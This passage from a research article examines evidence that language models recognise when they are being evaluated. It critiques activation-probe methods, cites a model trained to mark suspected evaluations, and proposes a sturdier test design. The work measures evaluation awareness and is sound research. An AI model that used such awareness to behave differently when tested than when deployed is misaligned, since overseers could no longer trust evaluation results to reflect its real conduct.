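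### Unreliable estimates and unaware models

None of these failures shows that models don't recognise tests. Noël presents the results as a finding about an estimation method, and Devbunova explicitly does not claim that evaluation awareness is absent. If two framings rank two models' awareness in opposite orders, the rankings are unreliable, but both models may still be fully aware. Likewise, if a probe follows format, the model may still represent being tested along another direction.

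Evidence that doesn't depend on these directions also suggests that models can recognize tests. Claude Opus 4.6 identified many evaluations when asked. Donnelly and colleagues' model added its symbol to 99.7% of its answers on the benchmark MMLU, but to 0.1% when the system prompt said the exchange was not an evaluation. The questions were the same both times, so the symbol does not depend on format alone.

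The evidence from activations is less clear. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on prompts from the common test set and applied it to reworded versions of held-out prompts. The probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.98, although the rewording lowered Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338. They conclude that the model still represents the distinction after its answers stop reflecting it. But rewording preserves each prompt's subject, and the two halves of this test set differ in subject, so the probe may be detecting subject rather than the distinction.

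A more convincing test would compute directions from at least nine or ten varied framings and report scores for each direction and for sign-flipped directions. It would then use prompts from a single source, with a separate sign of whether the model recognised each one as a test. Donnelly and colleagues' symbol provides such a sign in one specially trained model. For ordinary models, researchers would have to rely on changes in behaviour, from which they can tell that the model recognised some prompts in a large set as tests, but rarely which ones.
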